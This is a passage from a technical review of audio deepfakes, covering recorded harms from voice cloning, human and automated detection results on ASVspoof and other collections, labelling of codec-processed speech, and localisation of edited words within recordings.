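|---|---|
| General public | 235 |
| High-profile people, such as politicians | 150 |
| Celebrities | 112 |
| Voice actors | 61 |

These published counts add up to 558, and some voice actors also appear among the celebrities. The researchers added 2,221 Reddit posts and comments and 1,067 reports from 187 volunteers to these incidents. They used all this material to list 82 risks in six groups: privacy and safety, security and espionage, the reliability of information, rights and work, the conduct of platforms, and psychological harm.

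Forged statements by politicians are a small part of that list. In one case, harassers cloned voice actors' voices and used them to read out home addresses alongside racist abuse. Job applicants have used fake voices in remote interviews to get jobs with access to customer data. A voice actor reported that a games company cloned her voice for corrections it would normally have paid her to record. Another found that players had altered a game to make her character's voice perform pornography.

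The counts do not measure how common each harm is, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim they do. A fake enters a database only if somebody recognises it, reports it, and describes it in words the search picks up. Suppose forgers make 100 fakes of politicians and 10,000 fraudulent calls to private people. If half the political fakes but only one in 200 of the calls end up in a database, it will contain 50 of each.

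Journalists also have more reason to investigate a fake recording of a president than one of somebody's grandson, and victims of fraud may be too ashamed to report it or may never find out. Companies sometimes know about misuse and keep the details private, as Microsoft did when it withdrew VibeVoice's code. The volunteers' reports have a different bias, because just over half of the 187 volunteers were voice actors, many of whom the researchers reached through a trade association. Some of the reports also describe suspicions or fears rather than events.

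Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Not My Voice!* (2024) noted that voice incidents in one of these databases, run by the OECD, rose sharply from March 2023. Cloning tools had become easier to use by then, but journalists had also become more interested in them.

The databases contain even less information about the technology used. Sharma and colleagues found that most incident records list the deepfake technology only as unknown. The services that are named tend to be commercial ones such as ElevenLabs or Uberduck, possibly because these have brand names and customer records, whereas someone who runs an open model at home leaves neither. These records therefore don't allow an estimate of the share of real-world fakes made with a VAE.

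### Judging whether a voice is real

Experimental results probably overstate how many fakes people would catch in everyday life. Participants know that some of the clips are synthetic, while listeners outside the laboratory mostly have no reason to ask whether a recording is real.

Mai, Bray, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, played real and generated clips in English or Mandarin to 529 people. Listeners recognised the generated clips as fake 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. The speech came from systems that are now several generations old.

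Newer clones are harder to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners identified clones made with ElevenLabs as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The two experiments used different speakers and listeners, so the drop from 73% cannot be attributed to better software alone.

A detection rate also means little without the rate at which listeners accept real speech. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, measured both. Their listeners judged 62% of real voices to be human, along with 58% of clones and 41% of synthetic voices that did not copy a particular person. If half the clips are clones and half are real, then among the clips that listeners judge to be human, the share that really are is

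0.62 / (0.62 + 0.58) ≈ 52%

Guessing without listening would average 50%. In this experiment, a listener's impression that a voice sounded human was almost no evidence that it wasn't a clone.

Some of the cues listeners use mislead them. Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *"Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb"*, asked more than 1,200 people to classify clips from three widely used research collections and explain their answers. The participants recognised real speech more reliably than the machine detectors did, but many assumed that an accent or background noise indicated a human speaker. Current systems can reproduce both, and in the Pikesville case, the forensic analyst said a person had added the noise by hand.

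These experiments tested whole clips, not edited words in real recordings. The closest evidence on edits is still Jin and colleagues' test of VoCo, in which listeners took most of the automatic edits for original recordings.

### Judging whose voice it is

Alfie Malone, a Baltimore postman and podcaster, told the BBC that before he shared the Pikesville clip, he looked up genuine recordings of Eiswert and found that the voice was the same. Cloning software is designed to reproduce a person's voice, so a match shows that the clip sounds like Eiswert but is weak evidence that he said the words.

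Barrington and colleagues tested separately whether listeners mistook a voice clone for the real speaker and whether they thought it sounded natural. When listeners heard a real speaker and a clone of that speaker, they said about 80% of the time that the two clips came from the same person.

A listener can also tell that a voice is synthetic and still recognise whose voice it imitates, as with an openly labelled parody. A genuine recording can sound unlike a person's usual voice because that person was ill, whispering or on a bad line.

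A cloned voice may deceive even relatives, who know habits of timing and phrasing that a short sample does not contain. A public official told Sharma and colleagues that recent fake calls were convincing and that his wife had panicked several times. This is one person's account, but fraudsters who imitate family members evidently expect to deceive some relatives.

What listeners already believe about a speaker also matters. Malone, who is Black, said the words in the Pikesville clip matched discrimination he had experienced at school and at work. Another resident, who knew the recording was fake but was still angry, talked to the BBC's reporter for several minutes as though it were real, until her husband reminded her that it wasn't.

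### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes give speakers an excuse to deny genuine recordings. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and Sharma and colleagues list it as a risk. Their evidence is mostly people saying that they now distrust what they hear, rather than cases in which someone falsely denied a genuine recording.

In April 2023 an opponent of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released two audio clips in which Rajan seemed to criticise his own party and accuse members of it of corruption. Rajan said both were fabricated. Christopher (2023) had experts examine the clips for *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes*, an article in the magazine Rest of World. They could not reach a firm conclusion about the first clip, which was noisy, but judged the second authentic. If they were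 right, Rajan had denied a real recording.

Lawyers have tried a weaker version of the argument. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in a Tesla, the victim's family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements from 2016 on the safety of the company's driver assistance. Tesla would not confirm that the recording was genuine, arguing that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called this argument "deeply troubling" because any famous person could use it to avoid responsibility for what they said in public. She ordered Musk to testify about whether he had made the statements.

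True and false denials are hard to tell apart because they use the same words. Eiswert's denial was true, but many people treated it as an evasion. Michael Colborne, a journalist at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Kőváry Sólymos that people were already dismissing things as AI without proof. De Nadal and Jančárik add that politicians can also share a fake and claim to believe it.

How much a false denial helps a politician may depend on the form of the evidence against them. For *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's scandal and then of the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had watched a video of it. The researchers did not test audio-only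 recordings, like those of Rajan and Bass.

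## Detecting wholly synthetic speech

Detection software can measure details of a waveform that listeners don't notice. On one large public test, the best detector makes about one error in every 1,300 recordings, but it misses about a fifth of the fakes among recordings from social media.

### From recording to verdict

Most recent detectors begin with a self-supervised speech encoder, a large network trained on recordings without transcripts or other labels. It typically learns by predicting what belongs in short, hidden stretches of speech from the surrounding sound. Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026), in *Spooftral*, list wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM among the encoders that have done well in detection. Because the encoder already represents real speech in detail, developers need comparatively few labelled fakes to build a detector on top of it.

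*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025) describes a simple detector. The software sets the recording to a standard volume and filters it to reduce the influence of sound outside the 300 to 3,400 hertz band. It then takes 3.5-second windows, starting a new one every half second. A wav2vec 2.0 encoder turns each window into about 50 vectors per second of audio, which the software averages into one. A three-layer classifier turns this average into two scores, one for bona fide speech and one for fake speech.

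If the numbers are −1 for bona fide and 2 for fake, the score is

e² / (e² + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.95

With a threshold of 0.5, the window counts as fake.

Training raises the probability p that the detector gives to the correct label, usually by minimizing the loss −ln p. Lopez and colleagues multiplied this loss by (1 − p)² so that difficult clips count for more. If p is 0.95 for an easy clip and 0.5 for a hard one, the hard clip counts about 14 times as much under the usual loss and about 1,350 times as much under the modified one. They also tried more complex classifiers, which made no significant difference.

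Developers can also leave the encoder unchanged. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) took a 600-million-parameter encoder and trained only a classifier and some extra vectors. They feed these vectors into each of the encoder's 24 layers to direct its attention towards signs of synthesis. The classifier gave most weight to layers 2, 3, 19, 20 and 21. The researchers infer that it combines fine spectral detail from the early layers with longer patterns from the late ones.

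Weizman and colleagues instead asked an audio-language model, Voxtral, whether a clip was "spoof" or "bonafide". They scored each clip by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, adjusted for length. Before they trained the model for this task, a simple classifier did much better with features taken before the language model's layers (an equal error rate, or EER, of 9.75% on one test) than with features taken after them (19.09%). The language layers evidently keep the meaning of speech but lose some of the acoustic detail that distinguishes a fake.

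### What a decoder or vocoder leaves behind

A VAE decoder can blur speech by averaging over similar recordings. A vocoder that works from a mel spectrogram has to estimate how the component waves line up in time. Neural decoders expand a few dozen vectors into thousands of measurements for each second of audio, and the layers that do this can leave faint regular patterns, often at high frequencies.

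Adversarial training suppresses the faults that its discriminators can detect, but a detector may use faults that they miss. Sun and colleagues add that some text-to-speech systems pronounce common words consistently but rare words with an irregular accent.

None of these traces is unique to VAEs, and when a separate vocoder follows a VAE, the detector receives only the vocoder's waveform. A detector can therefore recognise fake speech without being able to tell whether a VAE was used to make it.

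Earlier detectors often relied on clues that had little to do with speech, such as the length of silences and the content of the highest frequencies. Trimming or compressing a file can remove these clues. According to Lopez and colleagues, detectors with self-supervised encoders generalise better and rely mainly on frequencies between 100 and 2,400 hertz.

### Attack A17 in the 2019 test

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions, held since 2015, that test detectors of fake speech. The detectors are meant to protect software that verifies people by their voices, for example in telephone banking. The organisers supply labelled recordings for training, then test the detectors largely on fakes from systems that the competitors have not seen. *ASV spoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes an edition based on studio recordings of 107 English speakers. Six synthesis and conversion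 systems produced its training fakes, and 11 others were used only in the final test.

Two of the attacks, A05 and A17, convert one person's speech into another's voice with the same kind of VAE, whose decoder receives the target's identity. A05 then builds the waveform from the result with WORLD, a conventional vocoder. A17 instead shifts the pitch of the source recording and filters it to match the spectrum that the VAE produced, without a vocoder. Much of the fine structure in its output therefore still comes from a human voice.

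Wang and colleagues tested two baseline detectors, which used hand-designed spectral features instead of a self-supervised encoder:

| Attack | Model | Source of the waveform | Seen in training | EER, first baseline | EER, second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A05 | VAE | WORLD vocoder | Yes | 0.94% | 0.16% |
| A17 | VAE | Filtered source speech | No | 19.62% | 7.71% |
| A13 | Network without a VAE | Filtered source speech | No | 26.15% | 9.57% |
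| A10 | Tacotron 2 | WaveRNN, a neural vocoder | No | 15.16% | 18.97% |
| A11 | Tacotron 2 | Griffin-Lim, an older method | No | 0.08% | 0.12% |

A17 was hard to detect, but probably not because of its VAE. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method of producing the waveform mattered more. The contrast with A05 is weak evidence for this, because the detectors had trained on A05. A13 is more informative because it filters existing speech, as A17 does, and was even harder to detect although it has no VAE. The best comparison is between A10 and A11, which differ only in how they produce the waveform and were both new to the detectors.

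Competitors did far better than the baselines. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2019* that the best entry, which combined seven detectors, had an overall EER of 0.22%. They call A17 the worst case, and each of the top five entries had its highest cost on that attack. However, this cost combines the detector's errors with those of a speaker-verification system, so even a perfect detector would have had a cost of 0.42 on A17, compared with 0.06 over all attacks. The best entry's cost on A17 was 0.44. Much of A17's reputation as the worst case therefore comes from how the cost is calculated.

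The perfect detector's cost is high because A17 rarely deceived the verification system. That system's EER was 3.92% on A17 and 2.48% on ordinary impostors who did not try to disguise their voices. It was 21.90% on A05, though with different speakers. A17 was probably both harder to detect and less like its target because it filtered a real recording and so kept much of the source speaker's signal. A fake of this kind would be of little use to a forger imitating a politician.

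### YourTTS in ASVspoof 5

*ASVspoof 5* (2024) introduced a harder test with crowdsourced recordings and adversarial attacks, which are fakes adjusted to mislead detection software. The main test set contains 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes from 16 attacks absent from the training data. The organisers started a new numbering of attacks, so A17 here is not the VAE converter from 2019.

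A28 is a pre-trained version of YourTTS, the VITS-based cloning system. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, give a detection rate of 99.58% on 34,414 recordings for pre-trained YourTTS, and A28 is the only attack in their results with those figures. Their detector and the one by Farhadipour and colleagues both found A28 the hardest of the 16 attacks and A29 the easiest:

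| Detector | EER on A28 | EER on A29 | EER on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadipour and colleagues | 7.74% | 0.48% | 3.60% |
| Neural Defend's ARCAS 290M | 0.32% | 0.06% | 0.14% |

Results from Neural Defend, a company that sells detection software, show that a VAE does not prevent detection. They also suggest that the VAE design is not what made YourTTS hard to detect in Farhadipour and colleagues' tests. In a collection called ShiftySpeech, the company's detector missed 11 of 255,940 fakes from six text-to-speech systems, including VITS and YourTTS. In another collection, it caught all 28,056 Bengali fakes made with VITS. This detector is much stronger than Farhadipour and colleagues', however, so its results cannot show that a weaker one would easily detect VITS fakes.

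Something specific to A28 may have made it harder to detect. Casanova and colleagues suspected that YourTTS copies the recording conditions of its reference clip, which would make its fakes resemble the varied genuine recordings in ASVspoof 5. Its decoder may also leave fewer traces because it was trained together with the rest of the model. Compression may hide traces too, since about 80% of the fakes that Neural Defend's detector missed had passed through EnCodec or a low-bandwidth version of the Opus codec. But the other attacks went through the same codecs, so compression alone cannot explain the difference. To separate these causes, researchers would need versions of YourTTS that differ in one component, as A10 and A11 did.

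### The range of current results

ASVspoof 5 allows a rough comparison of detectors:

| Detector | EER | Who measured it | Training data for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, the official baseline | 29.12% | Challenge organisers | ASVspoof 5 |
| Weizman and colleagues | 4.25% | Its developers | ASVspoof 5 |
| Farhadipour and colleagues | 3.60% | Its developers | ASVspoof 5 |
| Lopez and colleagues | 3.57% | Its developers | ASVspoof 5 |
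| Best challenge entry, 2024 | 2.59% | Challenge organisers | Outside data allowed |
| Hiya | 0.79% | Speech DF Arena | Unknown |
| Whispeak V2 | 0.71% | Speech DF Arena | Unknown |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 0.45% | Speech DF Arena | Unknown |
| Modulate VELMA-2 | 0.38% | Speech DF Arena | Unknown |
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.14% | Neural Defend | Unknown |

The three research detectors were trained only on ASVspoof 5 fakes, but their encoders had already been trained on far larger collections of speech, 4.5 million hours in the case of Farhadipour and colleagues' encoder. Farhadipour and colleagues also used a version of the test with seven codecs and applied all seven to their training recordings, so the detector was trained on the same types of compression used in the test.

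Speech DF Arena is a leaderboard run by academic researchers, who test open and commercial detectors on 14 collections of recordings. Selvarajan and colleagues, who looked up its scores in November 2026, point out that the researchers do not say whether they use the whole ASVspoof 5 test set. Neural Defend tested its detector on all 680,774 recordings in that set. The detector missed 302 fakes and flagged 219 genuine recordings as fake.

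Neural Defend did not tune its detector for any particular test, but its description of the model does not name the training data, which may have included ASVspoof 5, a public collection. A leaderboard with private labels offers some protection against this. The company Podonos runs one that tests detectors on modern cloned voices, where ARCAS 290M came first of 28 systems with an accuracy of 99.93%.

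### Why low error rates may not carry over

Neural Defend's own tests show how much depends on the recordings. The same model, with the same threshold, gave these results:

| Recordings | Fakes caught | Real recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 99.94% | 0.16% |
| Recent cloning systems, original files | 99.84% | 0.06% |
| The same kinds of fakes, replayed through a loudspeaker and re-recorded | 57.62% | 0.63% |
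| YouTube speech rebuilt by vocoders | 93.64% | 4.12% |
| Social media, 14 languages | 78.84% | 4.26% |

Re-recording adds the sound of a room, a loudspeaker and a microphone, which can mask the traces of synthesis. A forger could produce that effect unintentionally by filming a screen with a phone. Social media platforms compress the files, and users may add music. The share of fakes caught on social media also varied by language, from 97.0% for Spanish to 22.7% for Russian, though the Russian sample included only 44 fakes.

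A lower threshold would recover few of the missed social media fakes. Half of them scored 0.007 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so the detector had confidently classified them as real. The detector's overall equal error rate on this collection was 11.05%, compared with 27.65% for the best academic detector tested.

The academic detectors' results depended heavily on their training data. One design had an EER of 49.40%, close to guessing, after training on ASVspoof 2019, and 27.65% after training on SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech recorded in ordinary conditions. *SpoofCeleb* (2024) explains that most collections contain clean, high-quality real speech because developers need such recordings to train text-to-speech systems. A detector trained on them gets few examples of noisy genuine speech. But noise alone does not make a test hard. Farhadipour and colleagues got an EER of 0.03%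 with a detector trained and tested on separate parts of SpoofCeleb.

Lopez and colleagues investigated a failure of this kind. One of their detectors, trained on ASVspoof 2019 and a private collection, had an equal error rate of 0.28% on the 2019 test but 19.26% on a sample from the ASVspoof 5 test. It recognised the fakes from every attack almost perfectly. The errors came from authentic recordings that it mistook for fakes after codecs had compressed them, in some cases severely.

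Training the detector on ASVspoof 5 reduced the EER to 7.68%. Adding speech compressed with EnCodec, the most difficult codec in the test, only reduced it to 7.58%, while adding noise, room echo and other distortions instead reduced it to 3.57%. The detector evidently needed more varied genuine speech in general, not only examples of that codec.

New synthesis methods cause a separate problem. Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, built a collection of fakes from six systems based on neural codecs or similar speech codes, including CosyVoice2 and the open-source cloning system Chatterbox. They added ordinary genuine speech and genuine speech that had passed through neural codecs. These are the EERs for one of their two detectors, which uses a wav2vec 2.0 encoder:

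| Test | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on the new collection |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 9.07% | 51.63% |
| New fakes and ordinary real speech | 33.09% | 10.67% |
| New fakes and codec-processed real speech | 45.33% | 22.06% |
| Whole new collection | 43.13% | 20.35% |

Training on the new fakes helped the first detector, but its equal error rate (EER) on the whole collection stayed near 20%. The other detector did little better, at 19.35%. After the same training, the first detector did slightly worse than guessing on ASVspoof 5.

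The training data included no speech from two of the six systems, Chatterbox and Llasa. The EER for Chatterbox was only 9.25%, probably because it uses the same speech codes as CosyVoice2, which the detector had trained on. The EER for Llasa, which uses a codec absent from the training data, was 23.75%. Detectors therefore seem to generalize best to new systems that share a component with one they were trained on.

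### Real speech that has passed through a neural codec

A neural codec can be used both to compress phone calls and to produce synthetic speech. On a call compressed this way, a network generates the waveform that the listener hears, but the words, voice and delivery are the caller's own. Researchers disagree about whether to train detectors to label such audio as real or fake. The same question applies to a recording that has only passed through a VAE's encoder and decoder.

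CodecFake+, another research collection, labels resynthesised speech as fake. Resynthesis leaves traces of the codec that also occur in speech from generators using the same codec, so developers can easily produce training examples this way. But a detector trained on them may reject honest callers. Xiao and colleagues found signs of this problem even before they added any resynthesised speech to the training data. Error rates for genuine speech were highest with EnCodec, Mimi and DAC, the three codecs that appeared only in the fake speech used for training.

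They then replaced about half of the genuine training recordings with resynthesised versions from one codec, and tried both labels. The EER on the whole collection, which started at 20.35%, changed as follows:

| Codec added to training | Labelled bona fide | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 14.2% | 25.1% |
| Mimi | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| DAC | 12.4% | 28.5% |
| XCodec2 | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The bona fide label did much better for three of the codecs, but the test favoured it because Xiao and colleagues always counted resynthesised real speech as bona fide when scoring. A fairer test of the fake label uses only ordinary real speech and synthetic fakes. Even in that test, the fake label raised this detector's EER from 10.7% to between 11.3% and 16.0%, depending on the codec. The fake label was supposed to improve detection of codec-based fakes, but no improvement appeared.

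Labelling codec output as bona fide can also make detectors less accurate. When the researchers labelled Mimi's output as real, the EER for CSM, a speech generator that uses Mimi, rose from 7.5% to 14.3% with one detector and from 4.3% to 16.3% with the other. Mimi was designed largely for speech generation, so its resynthesised speech may closely resemble CSM's fakes. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the codec's purpose matters, and warn that labelling the output of codecs designed for compression, such as EnCodec and DAC, as fake can make detectors reject genuine speech.

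Whether a detector's result counts as correct can depend on how a dataset labels real speech that has passed through a codec. In CodecFake+, Neural Defend's detector flagged 98.63% of real speech that had passed through 31 codecs, and these count as correct detections. Under Xiao and colleagues' rule, they would all be false alarms. ASVspoof 5 labels genuine speech compressed with EnCodec as bona fide, and the same detector accepted 99.67% of it. The two collections use different codecs and source recordings, which may explain the difference in results. The detector may also have learned features that distinguish the collections.

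A bank that receives calls through a neural codec needs genuine speech from that codec labelled bona fide, or it will turn away customers, but a forensic examiner looking for unprocessed recordings needs the same speech labelled fake. A third label for resynthesised speech would let each of them decide how to treat it, but the detector would still have to distinguish a genuine caller's codec output from a synthetic voice produced by the same decoder.

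### Searching for rare fakes

Suppose a phone company screens a million calls, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that misclassifies 1% of fake calls and 1% of genuine ones. It catches 99 of the fakes but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls, so only about one alarm in 102 is correct.

The results from Neural Defend's detector, applied to the same million calls, show how much the outcome depends on the recordings:

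| Error rates | Fakes caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in both directions | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| As on ASVspoof 5 | 100 | About 1,600 | 6% |
| As on social media | 79 | About 42,600 | 0.2% |

A second detector would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it also had a 1% error rate in both directions, it would flag 98 of the 99 fakes but only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, both detectors may misclassify the same badly compressed calls.

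Tests of detectors assume that fakes are much more common than they are in practice. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the ASVspoof 5 rules, which assume that 5% of attempts to pass a voice check are fake. At that rate, a million calls would include 50,000 fakes. A detector that misjudged 1% of both real and fake calls would raise 49,500 correct alarms and 9,500 false ones, so about 84% of its alarms would be correct.

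Tan and colleagues also show how to correct a score for the share of fakes in the training data. Take the earlier clip, with −1 for bona fide and 2 for fake, and suppose that nine-tenths of the training recordings were fake. Unless training has already compensated for the imbalance, the score of 0.95 reflects it as well as the evidence in the clip. The correction subtracts the logarithm of each label's share in training:

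Bona fide: −1 − ln 0.1 ≈ 1.30

Fake: 2 − ln 0.9 ≈ 2.11

The difference is now 0.81, and e^0.81 is about 2.2, so the sound is only 2.2 times as probable if the clip is fake as if it is genuine. If one call in 10,000 is fake, this one has about a 0.02% chance of being fake, even though the detector's score was 0.95.

Suppose a journalist has one suspicious recording, and other evidence makes it equally likely to be real or fake. If the detector performs as Neural Defend's did on social media, an alarm raises the probability of a fake from 50% to about 95%. If the detector finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 18%.

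## Locating the altered part of a recording

A detector that gives one score per file suits a recording that is entirely real or entirely fake. Localisation is the task of finding the altered part when only some of a recording is fake. For example, in ten seconds of the politician's speech, the only fake part might be the word "stole", which lasts 0.4 seconds, or 4% of the file.

### Joins, rooms and mains hum

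Forensic examiners looked for edits long before synthetic speech was convincing. The traces that splicing leaves are often inaudible, but software can measure them.

The sudden jump in the waveform at a join contains energy at many frequencies, so the join appears in a spectrogram as a thin vertical streak. The streak is most visible at frequencies where speech has little energy.

Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Splicing Artifacts in Partially Fake Speech Signals*, used these streaks to detect splicing without training a network. They took a frequency band with almost no speech in it, measured its level in each window, and subtracted the lowest level from the highest. A large difference suggests splicing. For example, if the band stays near −90 decibels but rises to −60 at a join, the difference is 30 decibels. The equal error rate (EER) was 6.16% on PartialSpoof,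 a collection of partly fake English speech, and 7.36% on HAD, a similar collection in Mandarin. The method needs a nearly silent band, so it did little better than guessing on spliced files made from crowdsourced recordings, which have more sound at all frequencies.

Echo can also reveal an edit. If someone says "I stole" in a hall where sound takes a second and a half to die away, the echo of "I" should still be present underneath "stole". If somebody pasted in "stole" from a recording made in a small office, the echo breaks off at the join. Software can estimate the echo and the microphone's effect in each stretch of a recording and look for a stretch that differs from its neighbours. This clue is weaker when a generator copies the room's acoustics along with the voice.

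Mains hum has a frequency of 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. At 50 hertz, each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so cutting out 0.41 seconds removes 20 and a half cycles, and the hum can jump from a peak to a trough at the cut. A pasted word may also bring a different hum or none at all. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists mismatches in background sound and mains hum among the cues of classical forensics. But many recordings have no usable hum, especially those from telephone lines, which carry little sound at such low frequencies.

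### Why an average can hide a word

Many neural detectors classify the average of the vectors they compute for each 20 milliseconds of sound. When the last step is a simple weighted sum, the score for the file is exactly the average of the scores its frames would get separately:

s = (1/M) Σ w·hₘ

Here hₘ is the vector for frame m, w holds the classifier's weights, and M is the number of frames. The ten-second file has 500 frames, 20 of them in "stole". Suppose that genuine frames score −2 on average and false ones 6, and that a score above 0 means fake. The file scores

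(480 × −2 + 20 × 6) / 500 = −1.68

Without the edit, the recording would have scored −2. The false frames score far above the threshold, but the file as a whole passes as genuine. Ordinary variation between real recordings could hide a difference of 0.32.

In *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a detector trained on wholly fake recordings. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83% on wholly fake recordings and 14.19% on partly fake ones. Most of the partly fake files contained much more than 4% fake speech, so a single false word would probably have been even harder to detect.

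A localiser skips the average and scores every frame. Each score still depends on the surrounding sound, because the encoder uses neighbouring frames to compute each vector. Training requires a label for every frame, and a frame normally counts as fake if any part of it is fake.

Frame length affects the results. The word "stole" fills 20 frames of 20 milliseconds but touches only three or four frames of 160 milliseconds. With one model, the researchers got an EER of 12.84% for 20-millisecond frames, 9.24% for 160-millisecond frames and 5.19% for 640-millisecond frames. Error rates from studies with different frame lengths are therefore not comparable.

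Even at a fixed frame length, the error rate per frame doesn't show how often a localiser finds the altered word. In *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted whole stretches instead. A marked stretch matched a false one only if their overlap was at least half of the total time the two covered. If the altered word "stole" lasts from 4.0 to 4.4 seconds and the localiser marks 4.1 to 4.5, the overlap is 0.3 seconds out of 0.5, which is enough. On PartialSpoof, a localiser with a frame EER of 11.1% found 66.8% of the false stretches, and fewer than half of the stretches it marked matched a false one.

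Su and colleagues also tried giving each word a single score. For false stretches shorter than a tenth of a second, the share detected fell from 61.0% to 11.7%. A stretch that short may fill only part of a word, so the genuine part can dilute its effect on the word's score.

### PartialSpoof and detectors that learn the joins

*An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) introduced PartialSpoof, a collection of partly fake recordings, when other collections of fake speech contained only wholly fake ones. Its developers used software to swap stretches of speech between real and synthetic ASVspoof 2019 recordings in the same speaker's voice. The software matched the volume and searched for the points where the waveforms fitted best. It ignored the words, so the files only approximate a forgery meant to change what somebody said. The 2022 version added labels for six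 frame lengths.

Automatic splicing produced more than 100,000 partly fake files, but it also left joins in them. Negroni and colleagues trained four detectors on PartialSpoof and then removed the low-frequency traces of the joins from the test files. One detector's EER rose from 2% to 27.2% and another's from 0.6% to 43.2%, while those of the other two barely changed. When the researchers also removed the traces from the training files, the two weakened detectors recovered most of their accuracy. The fake speech evidently contained other clues, which these detectors had not learned to use because the joins were easier to learn.

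*WeDefense* (2026) reports a similar result from a method that estimates how much each moment of a recording contributes to a detector's score. The joins contributed most, and the pauses contributed more than the fake speech. In the 2022 PartialSpoof experiments, localisers also made more errors on short segments without a join, mainly when the speech came from synthesis methods that were not in the training data.

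A localiser that relies on joins will also mark harmless edits. Su and colleagues tested this by inserting 0.4 seconds of a speaker's genuine speech into another genuine recording of the same speaker. A localiser trained on PartialSpoof had a false alarm rate of 2.89% on unedited speech and 25.63% on these splices. Adding similar splices to the training data reduced the false alarm rate on splices to 5.48%, but the share of synthetic speech it missed rose from 8.98% to 22.31%. With a stricter threshold, the extra training still reduced false alarms and had no clear effect on misses. The researchers caution that their test doesn't isolate which trace of the splicing caused the alarms.

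These alarms count as errors only if the aim is to find synthetic speech. An examiner who wants to know whether somebody shortened "I never said I won the election" needs software that marks a join between two genuine pieces.

Newer localisers try to use more than the joins. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) describes one that first finds the joins and then classifies each segment between them as a whole. In *Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning*, Mao, Huang and Qian (2026) train the network to learn where each frame lies within its segment. They also mix pieces of different recordings so that the network has to learn what the inside of a false segment sounds like. *Boundary and Intra-Segment Learning for Partial Audio Deepfake Localization* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports an EER of 2.52% on PartialSpoof for a localiser that learns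 from both the joins and the segments between them.

### PartialEdit and unfamiliar editors

Infilling produces smoother joins than splicing does, so detectors trained only on PartialSpoof perform poorly on infilled speech. In the PartialEdit experiments (2025), a whole-file detector trained on PartialSpoof had an EER of 2.55% on that collection and 23.72% on PartialEdit. When trained only on PartialEdit, it had an EER of 2.14% on PartialEdit and 23.06% on PartialSpoof. Training on both collections gave EERs of 2.61% and 3.00%.

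Zhang and colleagues also trained localisers on each of PartialEdit's four editing systems and tested them on all four. These are the EERs for 20-millisecond frames:

| Trained on | VoiceCraft | SSR-Speech | Audiobox-Speech | Audiobox | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft | 3.80% | 3.61% | 6.79% | 7.75% | 7.10% |
| SSR-Speech | 6.50% | 3.57% | 9.17% | 9.33% | 9.51% |
| Audiobox-Speech | 22.35% | 20.86% | 0.11% | 0.14% | 15.26% |
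| Audiobox | 16.32% | 15.32% | 0.17% | 0.11% | 11.77% |
| All four | 4.07% | 3.30% | 0.18% | 0.16% | 2.77% |

Localisers did best on the system they had trained on and its relative, because SSR-Speech builds on VoiceCraft and the two Audiobox versions share a design. The VoiceCraft localiser transferred better to the other pair than the Audiobox localiser did. Its EER roughly doubled on Audiobox, from 3.80% to 7.75%, whereas the Audiobox localiser's rose from 0.11% to 16.32% on VoiceCraft. Audiobox may leave a trace so distinctive that a localiser trained on it learns to detect little else.

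The 2.77% error rate in the last row is encouraging, but at that rate a localiser would still make mistakes in the ten-second file. It would mark as false about 19 of the 20 false frames and about 13 of the 480 genuine ones. An examiner could still pick out the word "stole" if the mistakes were scattered, because it would appear as an almost unbroken run of marked frames.

PartialEdit's files are original recordings with edited words pasted in. When the researchers tested a localiser trained on such files on clips that had passed through the codec in full, its EER rose from 3.57% to 47.14%, close to guessing. Its training data had contained no genuine words with codec traces, and those traces now covered the whole clip. The researchers trained a second localiser with codec-processed real speech as genuine and fully codec-processed edits as fake. Its EER was 5.30% on the fully processed clips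 but 10.73% on the pasted version.

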